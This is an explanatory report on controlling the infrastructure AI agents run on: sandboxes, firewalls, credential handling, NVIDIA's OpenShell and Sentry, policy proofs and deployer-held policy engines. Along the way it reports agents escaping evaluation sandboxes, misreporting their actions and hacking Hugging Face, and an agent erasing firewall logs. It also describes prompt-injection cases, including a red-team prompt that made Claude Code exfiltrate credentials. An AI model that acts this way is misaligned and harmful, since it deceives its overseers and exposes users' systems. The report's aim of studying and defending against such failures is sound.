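# Control over the infrastructure AI agents run on: sandboxes, verification and vendor concentration

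## The parts of the system an AI agent runs on

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, running code or using other systems. The model produces only text. Other software runs the commands in that text, limits what they can reach, holds the passwords and keeps a record of what happened. Sometimes the organisation that deploys the agent (the deployer) runs this software itself, but often it is run by a vendor, a company that supplies the model, the surrounding software or both. The vendor may also write the rules the agent works under and keep the fullest record of its actions.

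*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, a list of available tools and any stored notes. The model returns either a final answer or a structured request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the loop reaches its step limit.

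A person decides what to do with a chatbot's output, but an agent's output goes to a computer that carries it out. If an agent gets a command wrong, the command may delete files before anyone has checked it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, states that every tool, data source and memory store can give an attacker another way in. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

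Practice has moved well past that advice, at least inside the companies that build agents. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's developers now routinely give Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, which Anthropic would have rejected outright a year earlier.

### The parts and their names

The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and results and turns its output into tool calls. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical agent as a model operating inside a harness, because the model alone cannot reach a file or a network. The execution layer is a broader term for all the parts of the system below the model that run, limit and record the agent's actions.

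Most of the limits on an agent come from a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, processes, networks and credentials the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) names two boundaries, around the filesystem and the network. A sandbox needs both because an agent with open network access could send out any file it can read, and one with open file access could change the programs and settings that confine it.

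Policy is the set of machine-readable rules that define which actions the agent may take. Zhou and colleagues find that current systems usually stack these rules in layers: a user's preferences, a project's settings, and organisation-wide rules that no single project can override. An agent usually has several enforcement points, which are places where software checks an action against policy and can block it.

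Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let an agent act on other systems. They are safest outside the sandbox because, as Anthropic points out, nobody can steal a credential from a sandbox it never entered. The log records what the agent did, ideally including every model call, tool call and result.

### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a bug report and asks it to fix the bug and open a pull request (a proposed change that other people review before it becomes part of the main code). The agent reads a file, downloads a package (a library of ready-made code) and writes to the repository where the project's code is stored. The details in this example come from Claude Code, which runs on the developer's own machine, and Copilot cloud agent, which runs on the infrastructure of GitHub, the code-hosting company.

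The first step is reading the file. On a laptop, the model can read a file through Claude Code in two ways, each subject to a different check. If the model runs a shell command to print the file, the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, but only if the sandbox is on, and it is off by default. If the model uses the built-in Read tool, the request bypasses the sandbox and the harness applies its own permission rules. A sandbox setting that bars commands from a folder therefore does not stop the Read tool from opening files there. To put both routes inside one boundary, a developer has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine. Either way, the harness adds the file's contents to the transcript, including any comments, and a good log records which file was read.

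Next the agent needs a package to run the project's tests. The model returns an install command, the harness runs it, and the installer tries to connect to a public package registry. In GitHub's product, the enforcement point is a firewall and the policy is an allowlist, a list of the outside services a sandboxed agent may contact. GitHub's default list includes the registries of a dozen popular programming languages, so this request goes through. If the command had tried to reach an unlisted address, the firewall would have blocked it and the agent would have posted a warning in the pull request with the address and the command.

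The firewall checks only the destination, so a harmful package on an approved registry passes. GitHub therefore also compares newly added packages with a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities. The firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its shell tool. It does not cover the setup steps that prepare the environment, or servers that connect the agent to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get around the firewall and tells customers not to treat it as a comprehensive security solution.

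Writing to the repository is the most heavily checked step. Only people with write access to the repository can start the agent. GitHub lets the agent push changes to only one branch (a separate line of work that leaves the main code untouched) and withholds the ordinary Git commands, so the agent has one narrow operation instead of a general-purpose credential. The agent's pull request opens as a draft, which the agent cannot approve or merge. The developer who requested it cannot give the required approval either. By default, the project's automated workflows do not run until someone with write access has reviewed the code and approved the run.

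This step also leaves the best record. The commit, or saved change, lists Copilot as author and the developer as co-author. It is signed and links to the session log, which administrators can read along with the audit events.

The controls grow stricter as the agent moves from reading to writing. This makes sense for preventing damage to the code, but it is less suited to stopping attackers, who get in mostly through what the agent reads.

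### Why the agent cannot enforce its own limits

A developer's instructions to a model, such as to stay inside the project folder and contact nobody, can fail because of prompt injection. In this attack, someone puts instructions into material the model will process, and the model follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool that receives a CV with hidden text telling it to approve the candidate. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it because databases can handle commands and data separately. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no such separation between the developer's instructions and the CV. David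 C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this.

In the bug-fix example, the instruction could be in the bug report, a code comment or the README file of the downloaded package. GitHub strips hidden characters and doesn't show the agent comments from people without write access. This blocks the easy ways to plant an instruction, but one could still be written in visible text in a package's documentation.

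Training helps, though how much depends on the attack. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, rising to 5–6% when the attacker could make 100 adaptive attempts. In the company's own red-team exercise, by contrast, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a prompt that looked like routine setup work but also told Claude Code to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. A network rule blocking the outgoing message would have worked regardless of who made the request.

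David C therefore recommends safeguards that do not depend on a language model. Pirch and colleagues reach the same view by comparing agents with operating systems. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, the tools to the limited set of services a user's programs may call, and the agent's runtime to the kernel, the core that decides which calls to allow. They examined four popular open-source agents that people run on their own machines. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in one shared context and enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, which is like an operating system relying on users to restrict their own access.

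### Execution, policy and audit

If the limits have to come from outside the model, someone has to write, run and check them. Execution means running the agent's actions and applying the blocks. Policy means deciding the rules. Audit means examining the controls and records, and has to be done by someone who doesn't operate them. In the example, execution covers the machine that runs the install command and the firewall in front of it. Whoever put the package registry on the allowlist made the policy. An auditor would later compare the log with the rules and ask whether either could have been changed secretly.

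Recent technical proposals divide the system in slightly different ways. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats the agent's runtime as untrusted, sends each action to a separate engine before it takes effect, and leaves the records to an audit service. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) separates making decisions from enforcing them. It addresses a problem in large companies, where one agent action may trigger four unconnected decisions, at the network firewall, the identity provider, the device check and the data classification gate. Each produces its own record from partial information, and an action can pass all four and still exceed the authority of the person behind it. *ZeroGate* (2026) includes a policy owner, a gate operator and an independent evaluator among its roles, and allows one organisation to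 hold them all as long as each duty stays explicit. These are designs, so they show how the work could be divided more than how companies currently divide it.

Dividing the work among teams can also make decisions hard to trace. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes companies in which the product team owns the model, engineering owns the infrastructure and compliance owns the policy. When someone challenges a decision, no team can reconstruct who authorised it, so the teams need to link their records.

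The records also have to be stored where the agent cannot change or delete them. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has broad write access. Even an intact log has limits as evidence, because after a successful injection it shows only an authorised call that worked, as Anthropic notes.

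Who controls each function depends a good deal on where the agent runs. In the table below, a provider-managed runtime is an execution layer that the vendor hosts and the deployer cannot inspect directly.

| Where the agent runs | Execution | Policy | Records and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | The developer's machine, usually with a vendor's harness | The developer, or the deployer through central settings | Records begin on the laptop; the deployer can audit what it collects |
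| Deployer's own servers | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer keeps the records and can admit an outside auditor |
| Provider-managed runtime | The vendor | The vendor sets defaults and options; the deployer chooses among them | The vendor produces the records; the deployer sees what the vendor makes available |
| Finished software product | The vendor, as a rule | Mostly the vendor, with some settings for the deployer | The vendor decides what the product logs and shows |

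Real products don't fit neatly into these rows. On laptops, Anthropic lets an organisation require the sandbox for every developer and ignore project settings that would loosen it, so the deployer sets the policy instead of the developer. A deployer that runs everything else on its own servers may still rent the model, in which case each prompt goes to the model's vendor.

Vendors of managed runtimes can give customers control over some policy while keeping control of execution. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), published in April, announced that a customer's administrators can set the firewall for all their repositories at once and stop individual projects from adding exceptions. GitHub still runs the firewall and always permits a number of hosts that Copilot uses to communicate with GitHub.

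Finished products usually give customers less control. GitHub's *Application card* states that customers cannot choose the model behind Copilot code review, its automated reviewer, and that the product may use models customers have not enabled in their own settings. Running a product on the customer's own hardware does not guarantee that the customer can monitor it. Anthropic isolated its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, and customers' security teams then found that their monitoring software could not observe activity inside it. Anthropic offers them event logs to retrieve afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

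### Who controls the rules and the records

Wang (2026) observes in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the same action may appear as a model call in one company's system, a tool call in another's and an approval in a third's. Each company can fairly claim to see something the others miss, but that does not settle who may authorise the action or what evidence must remain afterwards.

It matters who can change an agent's rules, who can see its records, and who can check either without relying on the people in charge of them. In the bug-fix example on GitHub's servers, the deployer can change much of the allowlist, but not the hosts GitHub always permits. The deployer's administrators can read the session log, which GitHub's system produces. The signature on the commit is evidence that Copilot made the change and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not cover which files the agent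 read or which addresses it contacted. The deployer has GitHub's log for that, and would need evidence from another source to check whether the log is accurate.

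## The case for a single vendor's integrated safety stack

A single company could supply the whole execution layer: the runtime that confines the agent, the engine that checks its actions against policy, and the monitoring that catches what the other two miss. Supporters argue that controls are harder to bypass when the agent can't access them, that layers designed together leave fewer gaps, and that most deployers lack the skill to build such controls themselves.

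NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, introduced a product based on this case on 28 September 2026. Its Open Agent Safety Platform combines OpenShell, open-source software that runs agents in sandboxes, with Sentry, a watchdog that monitors them from separate hardware. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes the design's three layers. The application layer holds the model, its tools and its data. The runtime layer, where OpenShell works, places the agent on a computer and enforces rules on what the agent can access. The infrastructure layer, where Sentry works, is the underlying hardware and network.

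### Why one supplier might do better

The argument for controls outside the agent starts from recent failures. In its launch post for the platform, NVIDIA (2026) points out that several leading AI companies have reported agents breaking out of their evaluation environments, and that some of those agents misreported what they had done. According to NVIDIA's press release, the agents in these incidents all got around application-layer controls to finish their assigned tasks.

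An agent without bad intentions may still stray when it meets a blocked action, a bug, a missing tool or an unclear instruction, and it may treat a rule in its prompt as one more obstacle to work around. The risk also grows with the length of the task. In an October follow-up, NVIDIA (2026) says that an agent that works for hours may download code, build new tools and ask for more privileges, so it touches more and more of the system it runs on.

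NVIDIA's analogy is the web browser. Early websites could run harmful code on a visitor's computer. Browser makers dealt with this by putting each page in its own sandbox and treating its code as untrusted, rather than relying on web developers not to write harmful code.

This is a good argument for outside controls, and Pirch and colleagues came to much the same view by studying open-source agents. It is a weaker argument for buying those controls from one company, because a deployer could put a sandbox from one supplier behind a firewall from another and both would still be outside the agent.

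The case for a single supplier therefore rests more on how the layers fit together. The four unconnected checks in the previous section show what can go wrong when they don't. In an earlier post, NVIDIA proposes a single policy layer as the remedy, under which coding agents, research assistants and automated workflows all follow the same rules on any operating system. NVIDIA also says that Sentry links the agent's interactions, the policy decisions and the use of tools and data in one record, according to ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*. An investigator with four separate logs would have to match them by hand.

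Having one supplier doesn't guarantee that the layers fit together, though. The gap between Claude Code's sandbox and its Read tool is within one company's product, and so is the gap in GitHub's firewall around MCP servers. A company that owns every layer is well placed to close such gaps, but it still has to find them and decide they are worth closing.

The evidence on skill comes from NVIDIA's own AI Red Team, a group that attacks systems in order to find their weaknesses. Over six months the team assessed agents ranging from simple coding tools to digital assistants that are always on. NVIDIA reports that the agents it could exploit usually failed in the same few ways, whatever framework their builders had used:

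- they had no access control on the agent itself;
- their tools allowed arbitrary code to run;
- nothing limited their outgoing network traffic;
- they could read passwords and keys in plain text.

OpenShell addresses each of these basic mistakes, which partly supports the idea that a ready-made runtime would help many deployers. But NVIDIA sells the remedy, and a list of common failures among exploitable agents does not show how many deployers make these mistakes, or whether they would need more than some advice and a few open-source tools to fix them.

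### How OpenShell handles a request

Suppose a developer wants an agent to read reports from a project's bug tracker and fix the code without changing anything in the tracker. *Airlock*, a 2026 paper by Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft, gives the clearest outside account of how OpenShell handles such a job. The researchers built a hardened version of OpenShell.

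The developer starts at the gateway, the only component users deal with directly. The developer uses it to create the agent and to supply a network policy listing the services the agent may reach, a filesystem policy listing the paths it may read or write, and any credentials it needs. The gateway also passes messages between the developer and the agent while the agent works. In a large organisation, one gateway can manage many sandboxes and give each team its own workspace and permissions.

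Next, the gateway calls the compute driver, which sets up a sandbox for the agent and a supervisor to monitor it, each in a separate runtime. These runtimes can be two containers, which isolate programs on the same machine. The driver then blocks all of the sandbox's network paths except the channel to the supervisor.

A small process called the broker runs inside the sandbox without special privileges and starts the agent as its child process. The broker uses seccomp, a Linux kernel feature that filters the requests programs make to the kernel, to catch every attempt to use a network connection and forward it to the supervisor. It uses Landlock, another kernel feature, to limit which file paths the agent can access. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, these limits still apply when the agent runs code it has just written or launches further processes, so the agent can't get around them by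 writing a script.

When the agent requests a bug report, the supervisor checks the request against the network policy. For some kinds of traffic, including ordinary web requests and MCP calls, it can check the action as well as the address. This lets it allow the agent to read from the bug tracker but not edit it, a distinction GitHub's firewall cannot make. The operator has to configure this check for each service, and without it the supervisor has less information to base its decision on.

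If the tracker requires a password or key, the supervisor supplies it through credential injection. The real credential stays outside the sandbox, and the supervisor adds it only after the request has passed both the network check and a separate check on the use of that credential. The supervisor then opens the connection itself and relays data in both directions. An attacker who takes over the agent could still misuse the credential for any request the policy allows.

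Abdollahi and colleagues warn that such controls are only as strong as the isolation between the agent and its supervisor, because an agent that takes over its supervisor can bypass the policy or alter the logs. They cite cases in which agents escaped from both containers and virtual machines. Their version moves the supervisor into a separate, hardware-protected virtual machine, so that it should survive even if the agent takes full control of the operating system it runs on.

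### What the policy prover can prove

Agents often need more access than anyone expected. OpenShell lets an agent request it, and Salesforce has connected OpenShell to its Slack messaging service so that people can approve or reject the requests there, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports. A busy reviewer may approve a change without seeing everything it permits, because a rule that looks harmless can combine with access the agent already has through another service.

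The policy prover is meant to catch this. It uses formal logic to check whether a proposed policy permits anything above a ceiling the organisation has set. It either proves that the permissions stay within the ceiling or produces a specific action that would exceed it. In the bug-tracker example, the ceiling might rule out all writing to the tracker. If a new rule would let the agent close a bug report, the prover could show the reviewer that action as a counterexample.

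This is more reliable than asking a person or a language model to read the policy, because the prover checks every case it models. But it proves less than some of NVIDIA's language suggests. Justin Boitano, the company's vice president for enterprise AI, said that OpenShell lets developers formally verify that an agent has enough authority to do its job "and no more", according to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Unveils Security Platform To Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* (2026). The prover compares permissions with a limit that a person chose, not with what the job requires. If the organisation sets that limit too high, a dangerously broad policy will pass the proof.

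The proof also covers only the permissions in the prover's model. If a request looks like a read and the model treats it as one, but the outside service lets it change data, the result will be logically correct but won't match what the service does.

### Sentry and the path to the model

OpenShell is software that runs on the same computers as the agents it confines. Sentry adds a check that runs on a separate chip, NVIDIA's BlueField-4. This data processing unit (DPU) handles network and storage traffic separately from a server's main processor. An agent that took over the main processor would still have to break into the DPU to switch Sentry off.

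The chip's position matters as much as its separation. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD systems, the DPU sits on the only path between the computer running the agent and the model. Whoever controls that path can see the requests and replies, and can stop the agent from taking another step by cutting the connection. A script the agent has already started might keep running, so Sentry also needs to be able to isolate the workload. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

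Software that NVIDIA announced for the same chip in May illustrates what a DPU can observe. According to *Vera BlueField-4 STX*, one tool intercepts file traffic, another intercepts network traffic, and both can inspect that traffic or enforce policy on it. A third examines the host computer's memory and reports to an outside security system. Sentry uses the same software family, DOCA, to inspect an agent's activity, confirm its identity and check its delegated authority.

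HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* notes that NVIDIA has not yet explained much about what Sentry's continuous monitoring and threat detection involve. NVIDIA calls Sentry's records "tamper-proof" because agents cannot reach the chip that produces them. That is a real improvement over a log that the agent can edit, but it does not protect the records from the people who administer the chip. An outsider who doubts the operator's honesty therefore gains little from it.

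The AI-generated summary that NVIDIA publishes with its launch post names five principles behind the platform:

1. **Verifiable policy.** Someone should be able to check what a policy permits before it takes effect, which is the job of the policy prover.
2. **Out-of-band enforcement.** At least one control should run separately from the system it watches, as Sentry does.
3. **Control of the path to the model.** The operator should be able to watch and cut the connection that the agent needs in order to continue.
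4. **Authority that scales with visibility into reasoning.** An agent should get more freedom as its overseers can see more of how it reaches its decisions.
5. **Shared responsibility.** AI labs, the businesses that use agents and the makers of hardware should each answer for part of the system.

The principle about reasoning is the hardest to apply. NVIDIA itself observes that some agents have misreported what they did, so a readable chain of reasoning may be inaccurate. Shared responsibility is also in slight tension with the case for a single supplier, because the customer still has to do part of the work even when every component comes from NVIDIA.

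### NVIDIA's own test

Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that NVIDIA tested OpenShell by having challenger agents try to get write access to a protected GitHub repository, in ten sessions of 30 minutes and two of two hours. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and erred once, approving a malformed proposal that contained write authority. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it became active, and the challengers never wrote to the repository.

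The episode shows why NVIDIA put a second check behind the reviewer. The reviewer is a language model, and language models make mistakes. The second check, which doesn't depend on a language model, caught this one. David C recommends this arrangement, and it worked at least once in the test.

Twelve sessions without a breach, totaling nine hours, can't show how often attackers would succeed. If the sessions were independent and each had the same chance of a breach, the highest breach rate that would still give twelve clean sessions at least 5% of the time is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)¹² = 0.05, or about 22%. The result is therefore consistent with a system that nobody can break or one that attackers would break in one session out of five.

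One mistake in 416 decisions is an error rate of about 0.24%, but it is more useful to know how many dangerous proposals the reviewer saw. If 400 of the 416 asked for write access, missing one would be a good result, but if only ten did, the reviewer missed a tenth of them. The check behind the reviewer had only one wrongly approved policy to stop, and it stopped it. That policy was also malformed, and software can reject a malformed policy simply because it cannot process it. If that happened here, the result is little evidence that OpenShell would stop a well-formed policy that granted too much.

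The test was also narrow. The challengers tried to get write access to one repository, which is a different problem from breaking out of a sandbox or smuggling out data. The longest session lasted two hours, although NVIDIA itself argues that risk builds up over long tasks. NVIDIA chose the challengers, the target and the time limits. This is a legitimate way for a company to test its own product, and the failure NVIDIA disclosed makes its account more believable. To estimate how much protection OpenShell adds, someone else would need to run many more sessions, including some without OpenShell for comparison, and count the legitimate requests that it wrongly blocked.

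NVIDIA has also made a much larger claim with less evidence. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an AI model repository that NVIDIA has since bought. Boitano told reporters that, "from what we know", NVIDIA's platform "could have stopped" the breach if AI labs had been using it for model evaluations. This is plausible because OpenShell blocks any network access that its policy doesn't allow. But the claim is untested, and it depends on what policy the lab would have written and whether the agents could have found a flaw in OpenShell itself. A fair test would rerun the same evaluation inside the platform with comparable agents.

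### What the customer keeps

A single vendor can supply the software without operating it. NVIDIA says that OpenShell works in a customer's own data centre, including on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. The customer then runs the software, sets the policy and keeps the records. With a hosted service, by contrast, the vendor also carries out the agent's actions and produces the log.

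The table below compares two ways of using NVIDIA's platform with Microsoft's GitHub Copilot cloud agent and Anthropic's desktop agent, both from the previous section.

| Arrangement | Who executes | Who sets policy | Who holds the logs | What the customer can take out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell on the customer's own machines | The customer | The customer | The customer | The records are already in the customer's hands |
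| OpenShell with Sentry | Whoever operates the NVIDIA servers | The operator of the servers | The operator of the servers | The customer has them if it is the operator; otherwise it depends on the contract |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub | GitHub sets the defaults; the customer controls much of the firewall | GitHub produces them | Administrators can read session logs and audit events |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's virtual machine, on the user's computer | Anthropic designed the isolation | The product records events inside the virtual machine | Event logs to retrieve afterwards, without live monitoring |

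The table does not cover Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents or the hosted agent platforms of OpenAI, Google, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and Microsoft's Azure. A buyer choosing among those should ask each vendor the same four questions and pay most attention to the one about export. Receiving a full copy of the log as events happen is more useful than reading it on the vendor's website, because a customer with its own copy can notice if the vendor's version later changes. Even then, the customer relies on the vendor to record events accurately in the first place.

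These hosted platforms may also come to share components. The Indian Express' *Amid calls for ‘pacing,’ a new Nvidia safety tool* (2026) reports that Anthropic is integrating OpenShell and the BlueField controls with Claude Managed Agents. A customer would then run Anthropic's agent inside Nvidia's enforcement software. This could usefully separate the company that makes the model from the one that makes the software that restricts it, but that depends on who can change the policy. If Anthropic operates both parts, the customer is still relying on Anthropic.

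### Whether this is lock-in

One objection to an integrated stack is that it ties customers to its supplier. Leaving becomes expensive once a company has written its policies for one runtime, trained its staff on it and connected its records to it, and the supplier can then raise prices or let the product decline. Analysts raised this concern well before the full platform came out. When NVIDIA promoted OpenShell in March, Ashley (2026) asked in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* whether it was an open standard or a product launch.

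NVIDIA has a good reply for OpenShell. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the software, including in commercial products. OpenShell works with open and closed models and with whichever agent the customer chooses. According to HotHardware, it runs on x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make, and on Arm processors. If NVIDIA abandoned the project or took it in a bad direction, users could carry on with their own copy.

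Abdollahi and colleagues used this freedom in practice. To fix what they saw as a weakness in how such systems isolate the supervisor, they moved OpenShell's supervisor and gateway into a protected virtual machine. They then measured the prototype's performance on an Arm development board. With a closed product, they would have had to describe the weakness and wait for the vendor to act.

OpenShell's open licence still leaves NVIDIA with considerable influence. The software launched as version 0.1.0, and companies that adopt it this early will depend on whoever does most of the development. Few deployers could maintain a security product alone, and those that chose an integrated stack because they lacked the skill to build one are the least likely to manage it. NVIDIA also has an interest in which hardware runs OpenShell best, and it advertises minimal overhead on its own Vera processors.

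The reply does not work for Sentry, which needs NVIDIA's BlueField-4 hardware. HotHardware reports that Sentry is available only on NVIDIA's own servers for now. Sentry is optional, and a customer who moves to other hardware can keep OpenShell and its policies, but loses the separate watchdog, the control on the path to the model and the combined record of activity. The case for integration is strongest for those parts, because a deployer could assemble a software sandbox from other sources far more easily than a monitor built into the network hardware.

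More than 100 organisations are working with the platform, including Anthropic, Microsoft and several large security companies. HotHardware notes that AMD, Google, Intel, Meta and OpenAI are not on the partner list and attributes this to their competition with NVIDIA in chips. That is the outlet's interpretation, and an earlier NVIDIA post names Google among its security partners for OpenShell. If rivals do stay out for commercial reasons, businesses that use agents from several companies will have several integrated stacks, and the gaps will reappear between them.

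Concentration also makes a mistake more damaging. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, notes that the security firm Wiz found a critical flaw last year in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit that could let a program escape its container. Because so many AI systems run on NVIDIA's code, he writes, such a flaw becomes a risk for the whole industry. A vendor with a large security team may well make fewer mistakes than its customers would, but its mistakes affect all of them.

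### The part a vendor cannot supply

Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told reporters the platform was a "step in the right direction." He has long argued that traditional security methods should surround the model. But he asked what a good policy would be. An agent needs access to real resources to be useful, and it is difficult to work out the minimum access it needs.

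NVIDIA can write the code that enforces a policy and the logic that checks it, but it cannot know whether a particular company's accounts agent should be able to open last year's invoices, or whether a hospital's scheduling agent needs to see diagnoses. A vendor's templates may be good enough for common tasks. For anything else, the decision requires knowledge of the work, which the deployer has. The deployer also bears much of the harm if the decision is wrong. This weakens the argument from skill, because deployers who could not build a runtime still have to decide what their agents may access.

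## The case for leaving policy and records with the deployer

Even when a vendor hosts an agent, the deployer that has to decide what the agent may access could also write those decisions into a policy, check each action against it and keep the records. The vendor would still run the model and the sandbox, but it would need the deployer's permission before the agent took any action with real consequences. Supporters argue that the organisation responsible for an agent should have the final say over what it does, and that this is hard when the organisation's rules and records exist only inside a vendor's product.

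### Why the organisation that answers should decide

Wang argues that a vendor may know better than anyone what its model can do, which is a good reason to let it test the model, restrict dangerous abilities and hold back a release. But it does not follow that the vendor should decide whether a bank may send a client's file to an outside law firm.

One reason is that the bank has to answer to the client and the regulator if the agent sends the file to the wrong firm. The EU's AI Act also gives deployers of high-risk systems their own duties to oversee and monitor those systems and keep logs. Wang describes the result as "accountability without authority" and cites an IBM survey from June 2026, in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

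The survey suggests that the mismatch is common, but not that more control would have prevented any harm. Companies are responsible for many things they don't control, such as their payroll software, and manage the risk through contracts. This part of the argument would be weaker if vendors agreed to pay for the damage their agents caused. The harm may also fall on a third party, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Giving the deployer the final say protects third parties only if the deployer has a reason to care about them.

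A stronger reason is that the deployer knows its own work. When an agent changes a setting on a live system, the vendor sees only a command and cannot tell whether that system handles payments or who has to approve the change. But this shows only that the deployer should write the rules, which it could do on the vendor's settings page, as GitHub's customers do with much of their firewall.

Keeping policy outside the vendor's product matters because a company may use a coding agent from one vendor, an office assistant from another and a few agents on its own servers. Rules in one vendor's settings don't apply to the other agents, and each product records approvals in its own way. Wang's preferred design, Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, therefore gives each action a certificate containing the approval and the evidence of what happened, in a form that works across runtimes.

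Wang cites products from Anthropic, Microsoft, LangChain and NVIDIA as evidence that the market is mixed. These examples show that deployers have a choice of products, but not how many deployers use several at once. Wang accepts that the argument is weaker for a company that stays within one vendor's stack, uses agents only for low-risk internal work and never has to show its approvals to anyone else, but expects few companies to remain in that position for long.

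The paper also rates deployer control above vendor control on five of six criteria, with vendor control ahead only on spotting dangerous abilities early. Wang chose the criteria and assigned the ratings, and admits to being closer to the favoured design than to its rivals, so the ratings summarise the argument more than they support it. The paper has no field test, but it names results that would count against it, such as one vendor's records proving good enough for approvals and audits across a mixed set of runtimes.

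### Separating the decision from its enforcement

A deployer can have the final say over what an agent does on someone else's computers only if that decision can be made in one place and enforced in another. Card payments already work this way. The shop's terminal sends the payment request to the customer's bank, the bank approves or declines it, and the terminal acts on the answer. For an agent, the deployer's policy engine would approve or decline actions, and the vendor's runtime would enforce those decisions.

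*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* sets out this separation in detail. One engine, which the paper calls the reasoning plane, makes every decision and sends instructions to the other four planes, which are the company's network, identity, endpoint and data controls. If an agent tries to place an order, the engine might instruct the network control to allow a connection to the purchasing system, the identity control to issue a short-lived credential, the endpoint control to check the agent's machine, and the data control to limit which supplier records the agent can read. The decision and each control's report go into one record. If a control that the policy requires for that action fails, the action does not go ahead.

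A single engine can also follow authority as it passes from a person to one agent and then to another. If *K*₀ is the set of things the person may do, and *K*₁ to *K*ₙ are the sets passed down to each agent in turn, the last agent may do only what appears in every set:

*K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ

Suppose a purchasing officer may read quotes, place orders and edit the list of approved suppliers, but permits a planning agent only to read quotes and place orders. If the planning agent asks a second agent to place the order, the second agent cannot edit the supplier list, even if its own account would normally allow it.

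In a test by the architecture's designer, a working version of the engine's core calculated the right permissions for all 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission the delegator didn't have. The agents and the four controls were simulated, so the test shows that the logic works as designed but is only weak evidence of how the engine would perform in a live deployment. The engine is also an obvious target, because anyone who takes it over controls every decision.

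### A purchase order on a vendor's runtime

The five-plane design mostly assumes that a company owns the controls that carry out its decisions. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) also covers agents that run entirely on a vendor's systems. AARM specifies what a product must do but doesn't supply one. It allows the check to run on the network between the agent and its tools, in the agent's own code, in the operating system's kernel or inside the vendor's runtime. The deployer of a hosted agent usually controls none of the first three, so the check has to run inside the vendor's runtime.

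For this to work, AARM requires the vendor to provide:

- a hook, which stops each tool call before it takes effect and asks the customer's policy engine what to do;
- enough information to decide, including the tool, the operation, its details, the user and the session;
- enforcement of whatever the engine answers;
- a receipt for each action, which the customer can export;
- a setting that blocks the action if the engine doesn't answer in time.

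The runtime has to wait for the engine's answer before running the tool. If it only notified the customer while the tool was running, the order would go out before the engine could refuse it. The engine can allow the action, deny it, change its details, ask a person to approve it, or defer it until more information arrives.

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, supplies two suitable rules for an agent that buys goods. It may order only from approved suppliers, and a person must approve any purchase above EUR 5,000, a threshold Koch chose for illustration. Suppose a factory applies these rules to an agent on a vendor's runtime:

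1. An employee asks the agent to order twelve replacement pumps. The agent compares quotes and prepares an order for EUR 7,200.
2. The vendor's hook stops the order and sends its details to the factory's policy engine, along with the employee's identity and a session number.
3. The engine finds the supplier on the factory's approved list. Because the price is above EUR 5,000, it asks the purchasing manager to approve the order.
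4. The runtime holds the order until the manager approves it. If the manager doesn't reply in time, AARM recommends refusing it.
5. The runtime sends the order to the factory's purchasing system.
6. The vendor exports a signed receipt that lists the action, the earlier steps in the session, the people and accounts behind it, the rule that applied, the manager's approval and the outcome.

If the supplier had not been on the list, the engine would have refused the order at the third step without troubling the manager.

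AARM also requires the engine to track what the agent has already done in the session. Otherwise, the agent could split the purchase into two orders of EUR 3,600, each under the limit. An engine with a rule that adds up related orders would allow the first and stop the second.

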